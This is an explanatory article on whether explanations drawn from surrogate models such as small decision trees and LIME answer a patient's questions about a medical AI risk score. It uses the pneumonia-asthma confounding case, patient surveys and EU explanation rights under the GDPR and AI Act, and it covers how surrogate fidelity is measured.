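# Does explaining a surrogate model answer a patient's question about a medical AI decision?

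## The model, the surrogate and the patient's question

Hospitals use computer models to estimate, for example, how likely a patient is to die of a disease or to return soon after discharge. Many of the more accurate models are neural networks. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets a network's internal numbers, called weights, by adjusting them until the outputs fit what happened to past patients. The result can be accurate but unreadable, even to the people who built it. When a patient asks why such a model reached its conclusion about her, a common response is to build a simpler model, called a surrogate, that imitates the network (the original model), and to explain the surrogate instead. Whether that explanation answers her depends on how well the surrogate imitates the original model and on which question she was asking.

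### How training sets the weights

A network from the 1990s is small enough to describe almost completely. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared it with seven other kinds of model in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*. They wanted to find pneumonia patients whose risk of death was so low that doctors could safely treat them at home. They used the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia in the late 1980s, from a database covering 78 American hospitals. Each record showed whether the patient died in hospital and held 46 findings from around the time of admission, such as age, asthma, respiration rate, blood tests and chest X-ray results. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 records and tested them on the other 4,352.

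The network had 63 inputs, because 17 of the findings went in twice, once as a number and once as a category. The inputs fed eight intermediate units, and these fed a single output between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of death. Every connection carried a weight. An intermediate unit in a network of this kind multiplies each input by the weight on its connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a smooth curve; the output unit then does the same with the eight results. Leaving out some constants, the calculation is

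p = s( Σₖ vₖ · s( Σⱼ wₖⱼ xⱼ ) )

where the x's are the patient's findings, the w's and v's are the weights, s is the curve and p is the estimated risk. The whole network had about 600 weights.

Training starts from some initial set of weights, usually random ones. The program feeds in a patient's findings, compares the output with the truth (1 if the patient died, 0 if she survived) and moves every weight slightly in whichever direction shrinks the error:

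new weight = old weight − η × (change in error per unit change in that weight)

The learning rate, η, determines the size of each step, and Cooper and colleagues set it at 0.1. Their program went through the 9,847 records 20,000 times, which took about a day. Nobody told the program whether asthma was dangerous. Records of asthmatic patients who lived moved the weights towards a lower output for patients like them, and records of those who died moved the weights towards a higher one. The final weights are the combined result of these adjustments.

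The trained network's weights are hard to interpret. Logistic regression, an older statistical method that Cooper and colleagues also tested, can give asthma a single weight, whose sign shows whether asthma raises or lowers the predicted risk. In the network, asthma has a separate weight into each of the eight intermediate units, and each unit mixes it with dozens of other inputs. Because the curve bends, the effect of asthma on the output also varies with everything else in the patient's record. Someone could read all 600 weights and still learn very little about how the network makes its predictions. Cooper and colleagues listed this as a weakness of neural networks, along with the difficulty of adding medical knowledge that the training data lacked. Their network was tiny, whereas diagnostic systems now often contain millions of weights (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026, *In Defense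 of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*).

### Two kinds of opacity

People who call a network a "black box" may be objecting to either of two kinds of opacity, which Søgaard (2024) defines in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*. A network has inference opacity when human experts cannot, on inspection, say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It has training opacity when they cannot, on inspection, say how, in general, its training data produced its weights. Søgaard attributes inference opacity to the large number of weights, and training opacity to step-by-step training whose result depends on the order of the records.

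Søgaard matches the definitions to two kinds of reason a doctor might give for a cancer diagnosis. The doctor might point to a feature of the patient's case, such as a patch in the upper corner of the scan that looks like a tumour. Or she might cite past cases, saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms turned out to have cancer. Likewise, an explanation of a network can refer to features of the input or to the training records that influenced the prediction.

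In both definitions, "on inspection" refers to what an expert can tell by looking at the network, so Søgaard leaves open whether some further tool or record could supply the answer. It is also possible to get one kind of answer without the other. A doctor who reads a negative weight on asthma in a logistic regression knows that asthma lowers the score, but she can't tell from the weight what about the past patients produced it. The pneumonia project of the 1990s ran into an alarming case of this problem.

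### The asthma rule

One of the methods the project tested was a program that learned if-then rules. Its rules were less accurate than the neural networks, but people could read them. On one of the project's pneumonia datasets, the program learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than patients in general. The 1997 comparison does not mention this episode. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) described it nearly two decades later; Rich Caruana had been one of Cooper's co-authors.

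This is medically backwards, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but it correctly described the records. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to the intensive care unit, where aggressive treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017), in slides for a talk, added that people with a history of asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The 46 findings that Cooper and colleagues list include asthma but not the treatment a patient got after admission. A program learning from records like these had data on the asthmatic patients' survival but not on their intensive care, so it linked their lower risk of death to asthma instead of the treatment.

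The model's intended use made this dangerous. A model that rates asthmatic patients as low risk would recommend sending them home, away from the treatment that had kept the earlier patients alive. All of Cooper and colleagues' records came from people treated in hospital. They stated that using the predictions to decide who could stay at home meant assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That may well be reasonable for most patients, but it fails for patients with asthma because of how well the hospitals were treating them.

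The neural networks were the project's most accurate models and a strong candidate for a clinical trial. Caruana and colleagues report accuracy as AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network's lead over logistic regression was large on one dataset, at 0.86 against 0.77, but fairly small on the dataset of 14,199 patients, at about 0.02. On the larger dataset, Cooper and colleagues preferred to measure the share of patients predicted to survive who in fact died, and all eight of their models came within one percentage point of each other.

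The researchers nonetheless judged the networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. They reasoned that if the rule program had learned the asthma pattern, the networks had too. Caruana and colleagues called this certain in 2015, but Caruana wrote "probably" in his 2017 slides, which better fits the evidence they describe. Inferring what one model has learned from what a different model learned on the same data can lead to mistakes. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, cite several studies in which models with the same classification performance relied on largely different features. Here the inference was fairly safe, because the logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, and a more flexible method would be unlikely to miss a pattern that two such different methods both found.

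The asthma problem alone would not have ruled out the networks. Caruana and colleagues list several repairs, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients or removing asthma from the inputs. The researchers were worried about similar problems they had not found. In their hypothetical example, pregnant women with pneumonia also got more aggressive treatment, and the network had learned that pregnancy was protective. They could find the weight on asthma in the logistic regression and change it from negative to positive or zero, but they had no practical way to search the network for other such patterns or to know when they had found them all.

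Later work suggests that they were right to worry. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues went back to the dataset of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died, and trained a kind of model that is both accurate and readable. It is a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, and it has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a graph showing how much one finding raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map showing the same for a pair of findings. The pneumonia model had 56 such terms, few enough for a doctor to go through one at a time. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. AAAS's conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the pneumonia model was as accurate as the best neural networks the researchers had trained on the same data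 years before.

The graph for asthma showed the old pattern, with asthma lowering the predicted risk. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risk, which nobody in the original project had noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, that such patients get earlier and more care, but they had not confirmed this and called for further investigation before anyone edited the model. The edit would be easy, since one can delete a term or redraw its graph without changing the rest of the model.

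Even this model contains nothing about intensive care. Its asthma graph shows completely and exactly how asthma affects the score, but a reader who didn't know how hospitals treat asthmatic patients could not learn from it why the graph slopes the wrong way. Caruana and colleagues say that their models are based on correlation, and they leave it to human experts to work out the causes.

### Copying the model or learning again from the data

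The rule program, the logistic regression and the additive model all learned from patient outcomes, not from the neural network's outputs. Each is therefore a separately trained model, meaning a second model fitted to the same training data as the original. To build a surrogate, by contrast, a clinic runs a set of cases through the original model, records its output for each, and fits a simple model to those outputs, without using whether the patients lived or died. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the original's over a stated set of cases.

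Surrogates are a type of post hoc explanation model, Hatherley and colleagues' term for systems that reverse engineer explanations of a black box from its past inputs and outputs. Because these methods need only inputs and outputs, an outside party can apply them to a network without seeing any of its training records.

*Distill-and-Compare* (2017) shows the difference in a single experiment on auditing black-box scoring systems, such as one that gives loan applicants a risk score. The auditor trains a "mimic model" on the scores and an "outcome model" on whether the borrowers defaulted. The mimic model is a surrogate. The outcome model is close to a separately trained model, but it is trained on the auditor's records, which may differ from those used to train the scoring system. Both use the same features and the same readable type of model, so disagreements between them probably reflect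 a gap between the scores and the real outcomes. The method depends on a faithful mimic and an accurate outcome model, because a poor fit in either could also cause disagreement.

If a faithful surrogate of the pneumonia network had shown asthma lowering the score, that would have been direct evidence that the network had learned this pattern, which researchers in the 1990s could only infer. A separately trained model with the same feature shows that the pattern is in the records. A clinic that had only the separately trained model and presented it as an explanation of the network would be explaining the data and hoping that the network had learned the same pattern.

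### The patient

Suppose a woman with asthma comes to hospital with pneumonia. A neural network trained on past pneumonia cases rates her risk of death as low, which counts in favour of treating her at home. This surprises her, because people have always told her that her asthma makes chest infections dangerous, and she asks why the computer rated her low risk. The hospital's staff cannot interpret the network, but they have a surrogate model in which asthma lowers her risk score.

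When the patient asks "why", she could mean at least three things, and she may not have separated them herself. The output question is which of her details produced this output and what would have changed it. The origin question is why the model came to treat those details that way. The justification question is whether she and her doctor should accept the conclusion.

Suppose her network learned from records like those of the 1980s and picked up the same pattern as the rule program. The answer to the output question is then that her asthma lowered her score, which a faithful surrogate can show. The answer to the origin question is that earlier patients with asthma went to intensive care and survived. If the conclusion is that she can safely go home, the answer to the justification question is no. A doctor who gave her only the first answer would be describing the network accurately, but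 she might go home because of it.

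## Working out what the patient is asking and is entitled to know

The woman with asthma asked why the computer rated her low risk. Her doctor can start by asking what she had expected instead, to find out which of the three questions she means.

### Low risk rather than what?

Many why-questions are contrastive: they ask why one thing happened rather than another. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen built a theory of explanation on this idea in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He held that a why-question consists of a fact, a set of alternatives the asker has in mind, and a standard for what kind of factor counts as an answer. People usually say only the fact aloud. The philosopher Peter Lipton held that a good answer must cite a difference between the case that happened and the one that didn't, because a cause present in both cases cannot explain why they came out differently. Sune Holm (2023),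 in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, notes that people who ask why an AI system gave an output typically want to know why it gave that output rather than another.

The patient might be asking "why low risk rather than high?", which compares two possible outputs for her, or "why low risk when my neighbour was admitted?", which compares two people. These questions can have different answers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hospital's surrogate adds up a contribution from each finding to get the log-odds of death, as the additive pneumonia model did. The hospital counts any score below −3.5 (a risk of about 2.9%) as low. Her score is −4.0 (about 1.8%), and her asthma contributes −0.7 of it. Without that contribution, she would have scored −3.3, above the cut-off. Her asthma is therefore a correct answer to "why low rather than high?", provided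 that the original model behaves the same way.

Now suppose that the neighbour also has asthma and that the same surrogate gives him −2.9, or about 5.2%. The gap between the two scores is

her score − his score = Σⱼ [ fⱼ(her xⱼ) − fⱼ(his xⱼ) ]

where fⱼ is the contribution of finding j. Asthma contributes −0.7 to both scores, so it drops out of the sum. Something else must account for the gap, perhaps that he was breathing faster. "Because of your asthma" would be a true statement about her score, but it would not answer the question about the neighbour.

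The doctor who decided to admit the neighbour may not have used a model. The neighbour's records are also confidential, so the patient's own doctor can describe the kinds of difference that would lead to admission, but she can't go through the two cases side by side.

### Certainty, surprise and suspicion

In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025), Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm (a different Holm) list eleven questions that a patient might reasonably ask about a diagnosis reached with AI advice. One is again a puzzled comparison with a neighbour. Several are about the doctor, such as which alternatives she considered and why she did or didn't follow the advice. Others are about the system: how good it is, where it gets its information about the patient, whether it is racially biased, and whether its developers have a conflict of interest. Further questions, for patients who know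 something about machine learning, are about the training data and whether anyone has tested the system on separate data, including data from the patient's own population.

Ploug and Holm mark only four of the eleven questions as straightforward requests for an explanation, and just one of these is explicitly about explaining the AI advice. They arrived at the list by philosophical argument rather than by interviewing patients, so it doesn't show how often patients ask each question. They expect many patients to ask nothing, out of trust in their doctors.

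Ploug and Holm start from the philosopher John Passmore's idea that an explanation has to remove a particular puzzlement, so whether something counts as an explanation depends on what the asker already knows and wants to know. If an adult asks why Jones died, "all men are mortal" is true but useless. In their medical example, a patient asks why the staff used a contrast agent in her ultrasound scan. A professional might explain that the agent reflects sound strongly and so shows up blood flow, which is often higher in diseased tissue. If she wanted to know whether the doctors suspected a particular disease, or whether the agent had side effects, that explanation would not answer her question.

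They then describe three kinds of puzzlement that a patient is likely to feel on hearing a serious diagnosis.

A patient who wants certainty before making an important decision wants to know how well supported the diagnosis is. To answer her, the doctor has to explain how accurate the AI advice is and give reasons for relying on it or not.

A patient who is surprised by a diagnosis needs a contrastive explanation. She expected a different diagnosis, or none, and the doctor has to say why the evidence doesn't support what she expected. Ploug and Holm think this is harder when AI is involved. Human doctors reach a diagnosis partly by comparing rival explanations of the symptoms, so they can usually say why they rejected the others. Most AI systems go directly from the data to a classification without comparing explanations.

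A suspicious patient thinks that something may be wrong with the result or with how the hospital reached it. The doctor has to find out what she suspects before trying to reassure her, since a patient worried about commercial influence needs a different answer from one who thinks the staff can't use the software properly. The patient may also need more than an explanation. Ploug and Holm argue that she needs an effective way to contest the result, which in some cases may include a right to a second opinion.

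They conclude that current explanation methods give some patients only part of an answer, others an answer to the wrong question, and in some cases no explanation at all. These methods mostly report which features of the input matter and how much. That report is already a simplification, and the doctor simplifies it again for the patient.

Ploug and Holm go too far when they say that widely used methods describe how a system classifies in general and do not explain why it gave this patient this output. Their main example is LIME, which fits a simple linear surrogate to the original model's behaviour around a single case. By their own description, LIME varies the inputs around a specific output, so it is at least an attempt at the individual explanation they say is missing. A doctor can also draw a contrast from a model that does not compare alternatives itself, by entering the patient's record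 with and without asthma and seeing whether the output crosses the cut-off.

The rest of their argument does not depend on that step. Even from a perfect account of which details produced the output, a patient wouldn't learn how often the system is wrong, why her doctor believed it, or what the developers stood to gain. The woman with asthma had good reason to be surprised. If her doctor replies that the asthma lowered her score, she will probably be more puzzled and may become suspicious.

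### A justification that fits the patient's values

If she is asking the justification question, her doctor could answer that the model has done well in tests. Sune Holm calls this the Validation View. He argues that test results are not enough when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together, because they leave the two with too little to discuss, though he accepts that they may be enough for some medical decisions. Supporters of the view point out that doctors already prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. Holm replies with an example from Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her how accurate the system is and what side effects to expect, but not why it ranks this operation above the alternatives.

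Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) agree in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* that accuracy is not enough. They argue that the patient needs to see why the recommendation fits her own values and priorities, rather than how the model reached it. The reasons she is given don't have to be the ones the model used.

Their main case is Alice, who has advanced cancer and only months to live. She wants to be there when her granddaughter is born in six months. An algorithm recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy, and nobody can say why. Its designers built it to maximise quality-adjusted life years, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. Alice's doctor would have chosen chemotherapy, but he recommends palliative care because studies show that the algorithm does better than doctors on average.

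Muralidharan and colleagues object that neither Alice nor her doctor can tell whether this suits her. Two people with the same cancer and the same prognosis may reasonably choose differently if one is waiting for a birth and the other has settled his affairs. It also matters that the patient can see for herself why a choice suits her. A doctor who says "trust me, I have known you for thirty years" may be right about what is best for her, but he is still making the decision for her.

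They propose a hypothetical system called Justifiable AI, in which a second program, perhaps a language model, writes arguments that would support the first program's recommendation and lists the values each one depends on. The arguments do not have to describe what the first program did. For Alice, the second program produces one argument, that chemotherapy would extend her life by only six months and would make those months moderately worse. The doctor checks this claim against medical knowledge. Alice answers that six months is what she needs and that she can bear the discomfort, so she and the doctor overrule the algorithm and she has the chemotherapy.

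By this standard, a faithful surrogate may do harm. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a patient called Hal, for whom an algorithm recommends palliative care largely because he plays badminton, which happened to correlate with that recommendation in the training data. Palliative care does suit Hal, but for other reasons. If a surrogate correctly shows him how much the recommendation depended on badminton, he may reject good advice because it was based on an irrelevant fact.

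The chemotherapy case is weaker than it first appears. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that the algorithm may have estimated that chemotherapy would not keep Alice alive until the birth. Suppose it did, because of something in her record that her doctor had missed. The second program's argument about discomfort would then hide the fact Alice most needed. She would overrule the algorithm for a reason unrelated to its estimate, and she might go through the chemotherapy and still not live to see her granddaughter. The doctor's check would prevent this only if he could estimate her survival time as well as the algorithm, which is used because it does this better than he does.

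A patient who suspects that the system is biased gets even less from this approach. Muralidharan and colleagues assume that the system may be demonstrably reliable about the facts, and they leave the doctor to check that a decision fits the evidence. But this patient doubts that the system is reliable. They say, correctly, that Hal couldn't tell from the surrogate whether badminton was a good proxy for something medical or a sign of bias in the training data. But he and his doctor could at least learn from the surrogate what to investigate, which they couldn't learn from a justification written without regard to how the model works.

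The woman with asthma could easily receive a justification of that kind. A second program might generate an argument that she is young, that her blood pressure and blood tests are good, and that she would rather recover at home with her family. Every statement could be true, and the argument could fit her values. Her doctor might find nothing wrong with it, because it doesn't mention asthma. A faithful surrogate would show asthma lowering the predicted risk of death from pneumonia, and a doctor who knew any respiratory medicine would want to know why.

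Muralidharan and colleagues mainly discuss treatment recommendations, which involve weighing one value against another. They leave open what a system that only estimates medical facts, such as the risk of death, would have to justify. Two of the three have since argued for faithful explanations on other grounds. In *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) argue that doctors make better decisions when they can see why a model made its recommendation. In one of their examples, a model wrongly links a condition to a patient's ethnicity, and the doctor can spot the mistake only if she can see the link. For this purpose, they hold that a surrogate makes a model transparent only if its fidelity is high. They treat transparency as one benefit to weigh against others, such as accuracy, and do not claim that medical AI must be transparent.

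The two positions are compatible if the explanations go to different people. The patient needs a reason she can weigh against her own priorities, while her doctor, who has to judge whether the facts in that reason are sound, needs to know what the original model relied on.

### What people say they want

Researchers have also surveyed the public, and the results seem at first to conflict. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) reports a choice experiment in Denmark. The researchers contacted 1,678 people from a consumer panel, a sample meant to represent the adult population, and 1,027 completed the survey. Each respondent made twelve choices, each time picking one of three imaginary hospital AI systems or none. The systems differed in six respects, and the researchers used the choices to estimate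 how much each respect mattered.

The respondents cared most about whether a doctor had final responsibility for the decision, which carried 46.8% of the total weight. Explanation carried 27.3%, whether anyone had tested the system for discrimination carried 14.8%, and the system's performance carried only 6.6%. However, a feature's weight in this kind of experiment depends on how far apart its best and worst levels are, and the worst system offered was as good as a doctor. Ploug and colleagues say that including systems worse than doctors would probably have changed the result.

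A system with no explanation scored −0.836, one that was less explainable than a doctor's decision scored −0.270, and one that was equally explainable scored 1.106. Moving from no explanation to an inferior one accounted for less than a third of the total gain. These respondents mostly valued an explanation as good as a doctor's, and a rough account of which features mattered may be well below that standard.

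*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries held in Britain in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each with 18 members of the public. The jurors spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing the issues. They then chose between three AI systems. One gave a full explanation but was less accurate than human experts, one gave a partial explanation and was as accurate as experts, and one gave no explanation but was more accurate than experts.

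Of the 36 jurors, 31 chose the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes, and 33 did for matching donated kidneys to patients. Outside healthcare, only 9 chose the most accurate system for recruitment, and only 8 did for deciding how to deal with people accused of crimes.

The two studies are more compatible than they look from their headline numbers. The Danish respondents could have an explanation from a system at least as accurate as a doctor, while the British jurors could get a full explanation only by accepting a system less accurate than human experts. People may well want explanations once a system is accurate enough, but still be unwilling to risk a missed stroke to get them.

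The jurors' reasons also limit how far their votes apply to the woman with asthma. They saw little need to explain a stroke diagnosis because doctors don't usually explain one now, and they felt that a kidney patient mainly needs to know that there is a match. One juror compared it to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order the balls came out in. But a kidney match is good news and a stroke is an emergency, whereas the woman with asthma has time to ask about an unexpected result that conflicts with what she knows about herself. Another juror thought that an explanation would matter only in cases that went wrong, and the asthma case may be one of those.

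Results from more recent surveys still vary with the question asked. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports a survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which dermatology patients gave explainability a weight of 26.6% and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. The gap was wider among those who had already used AI, at 29.5% against 16.0%. Of all the patients, 41.6% said they would not rely on an AI system if neither they nor their doctor could trace how it reached its decisions. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* reports a much larger survey, in which 62.0% of 12,652 respondents felt positive about hospitals and clinics that use AI to help with diagnosis. This measures general goodwill, and people who like the idea of AI in hospitals may still want an explanation when its output surprises them.

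Participants in the Danish and British studies were not asked how they would feel about an explanation from an imitation of the system. The jurors' most accurate system came with no explanation, whereas a hospital with a surrogate would offer that system with an explanation that might be wrong.

### What European law entitles her to

Patients in the European Union may have a legal right to an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

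The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had found her uncreditworthy. The assessment company, Dun & Bradstreet, then gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. The Austrian court that referred the case to Luxembourg saw clear signs that this information was false. It apparently did not explain the assessment that led to the refusal.

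The Court ruled that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The right exists because people need to understand the reasons for an automated decision before they can effectively contest it.

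The Court did not discuss surrogates. A hospital can't satisfy the ruling by giving the patient the network's weights, so it has to simplify, and a surrogate is one way to do that. But the procedure "actually applied" to her was the original model's, so an explanation drawn from a surrogate describes that procedure only if the surrogate matches the original model in her case and on the details the explanation cites. If the explanation says that her asthma lowered the score when the network relied on something else, it describes a procedure that nobody applied to her. An explanation taken from a separately trained model would be even harder to defend.

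The Court also indicated that it may be enough to tell someone how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the output question, and a hospital can often answer it without a surrogate by changing an entry in the patient's record and running the original model again. A surrogate can suggest which entries to try. But if the hospital reports only the surrogate's prediction, a small error near the point where the output changes from low to high could give the patient the wrong answer.

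The ruling concerns how a system used someone's data to reach a result. On that wording, a patient can ask which of her details mattered and how they affected her score. It is much less clear whether she can demand to know how the training data led the model to treat asthma as protective.

The right also has a condition that will exclude many patients. It applies at least to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a doctor reads the network's score, examines the patient and makes up her own mind, the decision is not solely automated. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that use health data to limited grounds, such as explicit consent. In an earlier case, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. A patient whose doctor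 simply follows the score might use a similar argument, although applying a ruling about lenders to doctors is a considerable step. The Danish respondents most wanted a doctor to be responsible for the decision, but under the GDPR that arrangement can deprive a patient of the right to an explanation.

The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. Article 86 applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a significant decision about someone. If that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they have a right to an explanation from the organisation. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that this right covers decisions in which a human takes part. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For a hospital, that means saying what the score was, how much the doctor relied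 on it and what else she considered. A surrogate may help explain the score, but only the doctor can supply the rest. Answering Ploug and Holm's question about why she followed the advice would take much the same information.

Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include those used to triage emergency patients, to decide who is eligible for public healthcare services, and to assess risk and set prices for health insurance. Much diagnostic software is high-risk because it is a medical device or part of one, and Article 86 does not cover systems that are high-risk only for that reason. The patient therefore has a good claim under Article 86 if the hospital uses the pneumonia network to triage emergency arrivals, but probably not if the network is a medical device that estimates the risk of death for patients already on a ward.

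The start date of Article 86 is uncertain. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for Article 86 and for most of the rules on high-risk systems. The EU then amended the Act, and the new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI (2026)* explains that provisions the amendment did not postpone still apply from 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from the main requirements for high-risk systems, which suggests that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, so a hospital could argue that the right cannot take effect before the rules for those systems do. Until a court or regulator settles the point, a hospital would be unwise to refuse a request by arguing that the right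 has not yet begun.

### Which answer fits which question

The table lists what the woman with asthma might mean, what would answer her, and how much of the answer a surrogate could supply.

| What she wants to know | What would answer her | What a surrogate can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Why low risk rather than high? | The details that kept her score below the cut-off, and the changes that would have raised it | Most of the answer, if it matches the original model in her case |
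| Why low risk when my neighbour was admitted? | The differences between the two patients, and how each doctor decided | Part of the answer, if the same model scored both of them |
| How sure are you? | The model's error rate for patients like her, and the doctor's own findings | Nothing on error rates |
| Why did you follow the computer's advice? | The doctor's own reasons | Nothing, unless she consulted the surrogate before deciding |
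| Why does the model treat asthma as lowering risk? | What happened to the asthmatic patients in the training data, including the care they received | The fact that it does, but not the reason |
| Is the model biased against people like me? | Tests comparing its errors across groups of patients, and an examination of the training data | A warning sign, if it shows the model relying on a suspicious detail |
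| Does going home suit what matters to me? | A comparison of home and hospital in terms of her own priorities | Very little |
| Should I accept that I am at low risk? | Medical evidence about asthma and pneumonia, and a check on whether the model's estimate holds for patients treated at home | A reason for doubt, once her doctor sees what asthma did to the score |

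## Building a surrogate and measuring how closely it matches

How well a surrogate matches the original model for the woman with asthma depends on how the hospital builds it. The hospital can imitate the whole model with one small decision tree, or it can fit a short formula only to the model's behaviour on records similar to hers.

### A small tree for the whole model

A decision tree is a flow chart in which each branch point tests one finding, such as whether the patient is over 65, and each endpoint gives an output. To build a surrogate tree, the hospital needs the original model's outputs for several thousand patients. It sets aside some of these patients' records for testing and fits the tree to the rest.

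The fitting program starts with all these patients in one group. It tries every available test and keeps the one that best separates patients with high outputs from patients with low ones. When the outputs are risks, a common way to choose is to minimise

Σ_left (yᵢ − ȳ_left)² + Σ_right (yᵢ − ȳ_right)²

where yᵢ is the original model's output for patient i, and each ȳ is the average output on that side of the split. The program then splits each new group in the same way until it reaches a limit on the tree's depth. A tree three levels deep has at most 8 endpoints, while one ten levels deep can have 1,024. The explanation for one patient is the path she follows, so even the deeper tree would give her no more than ten tests to think about.

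Finally, the hospital runs the set-aside records through both models and counts how often they agree. It needs separate records because a deep tree can fit the quirks of the ones it was built from.

*Hybrid Explainable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Sensor‐Based Detection of Metritis‐Causing Bacteria* (2026) describes a version of this procedure for a veterinary model. The researchers fitted trees with depths from 2 to 10 to the model's predictions, measured agreement on 20% of the records, and chose the depth by accuracy alone. A hospital that wants a readable tree would have to set a lower depth limit and accept some loss of agreement.

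### A short formula for one patient

LIME, which Ploug and Holm criticised, is the best-known method for explaining a single output. The name is short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, and the method comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). "Model-agnostic" means that it works on any model. For our patient, it would work like this:

1. The program lists the details of her record and treats each one as a switch that is on (as it is for her) or off.
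2. It makes thousands of altered copies of the record, each with a random selection of details switched off.
3. It runs every copy through the original model and saves the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to her real record.
5. It picks a handful of details and fits a linear formula that predicts the saved outputs from them, with the heavily weighted copies counting most.

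The software can switch off asthma by changing the entry to "no asthma". But a patient always has a breathing rate, so the software has to replace it with another value, often one typical of other patients.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the patient's record, f is the original model, and g is a candidate surrogate from a family G of simple models, such as linear formulas. L measures how badly g matches f near x, and πₓ defines what counts as near. Ω measures how complicated g is. "Argmin" means the candidate with the smallest total of L and Ω, and the explanation, ξ(x), is that candidate.

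For linear formulas, they measure the mismatch as

L = Σ πₓ(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )², with πₓ(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

where z is an altered copy, z′ is the same copy written as a row of switches, and D is its distance from the real record. The width σ sets how quickly a copy loses influence as it gets further away. If D is the number of details changed and σ is 2, a copy with one change has a weight of 0.78 and a copy with four changes has a weight of 0.02. If σ is 4, the weights are 0.94 and 0.37, so the distant copies have much more say.

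In their experiments, Ω adds no penalty to a formula that uses up to K details and rules out any formula that uses more. Finding the best K details exactly would take too long, so the program first selects K of them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero. It then fits the formula using those K details by least squares, still counting nearer copies more. For the woman with asthma, the resulting formula might have five terms, including −0.7 for asthma.

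Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose workings they knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, and limited each model to at most ten words per review. On average, LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of the words the model had used. This is good evidence, but only about models simple enough to need no surrogate. Nobody could run the same test on an unreadable network, because it requires a correct list of the words the model used.

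They also showed that LIME can expose a pattern much like the asthma one. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

### Agreement on average and agreement for her

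Fidelity, in its simplest form, is the share of cases in which the surrogate and the original model give the same output. It compares only outputs, and two models can give the same output for different reasons. If the hospital reports a single figure for all patients, that figure can also mislead about how often the models agree.

Suppose the hospital tests a tree on 1,000 new patients and finds that it agrees with the network on 950 of them. Sixty of the patients have asthma, and they account for 40 of the 50 disagreements.

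| Patients | Number | Same output from both models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| Without asthma | 940 | 930 | 99% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The hospital could correctly report a fidelity of 95%, even though the tree's output differs from the network's for two-thirds of patients with asthma.

A small tree could easily leave out asthma, because the fitting program picks the tests that most reduce the total error, and a test that matters for only 6% of patients may not reduce it by much. The tree would then rate many asthmatic patients as high risk when the network rates them low, and a doctor reading it would not learn that asthma lowers the network's risk estimate.

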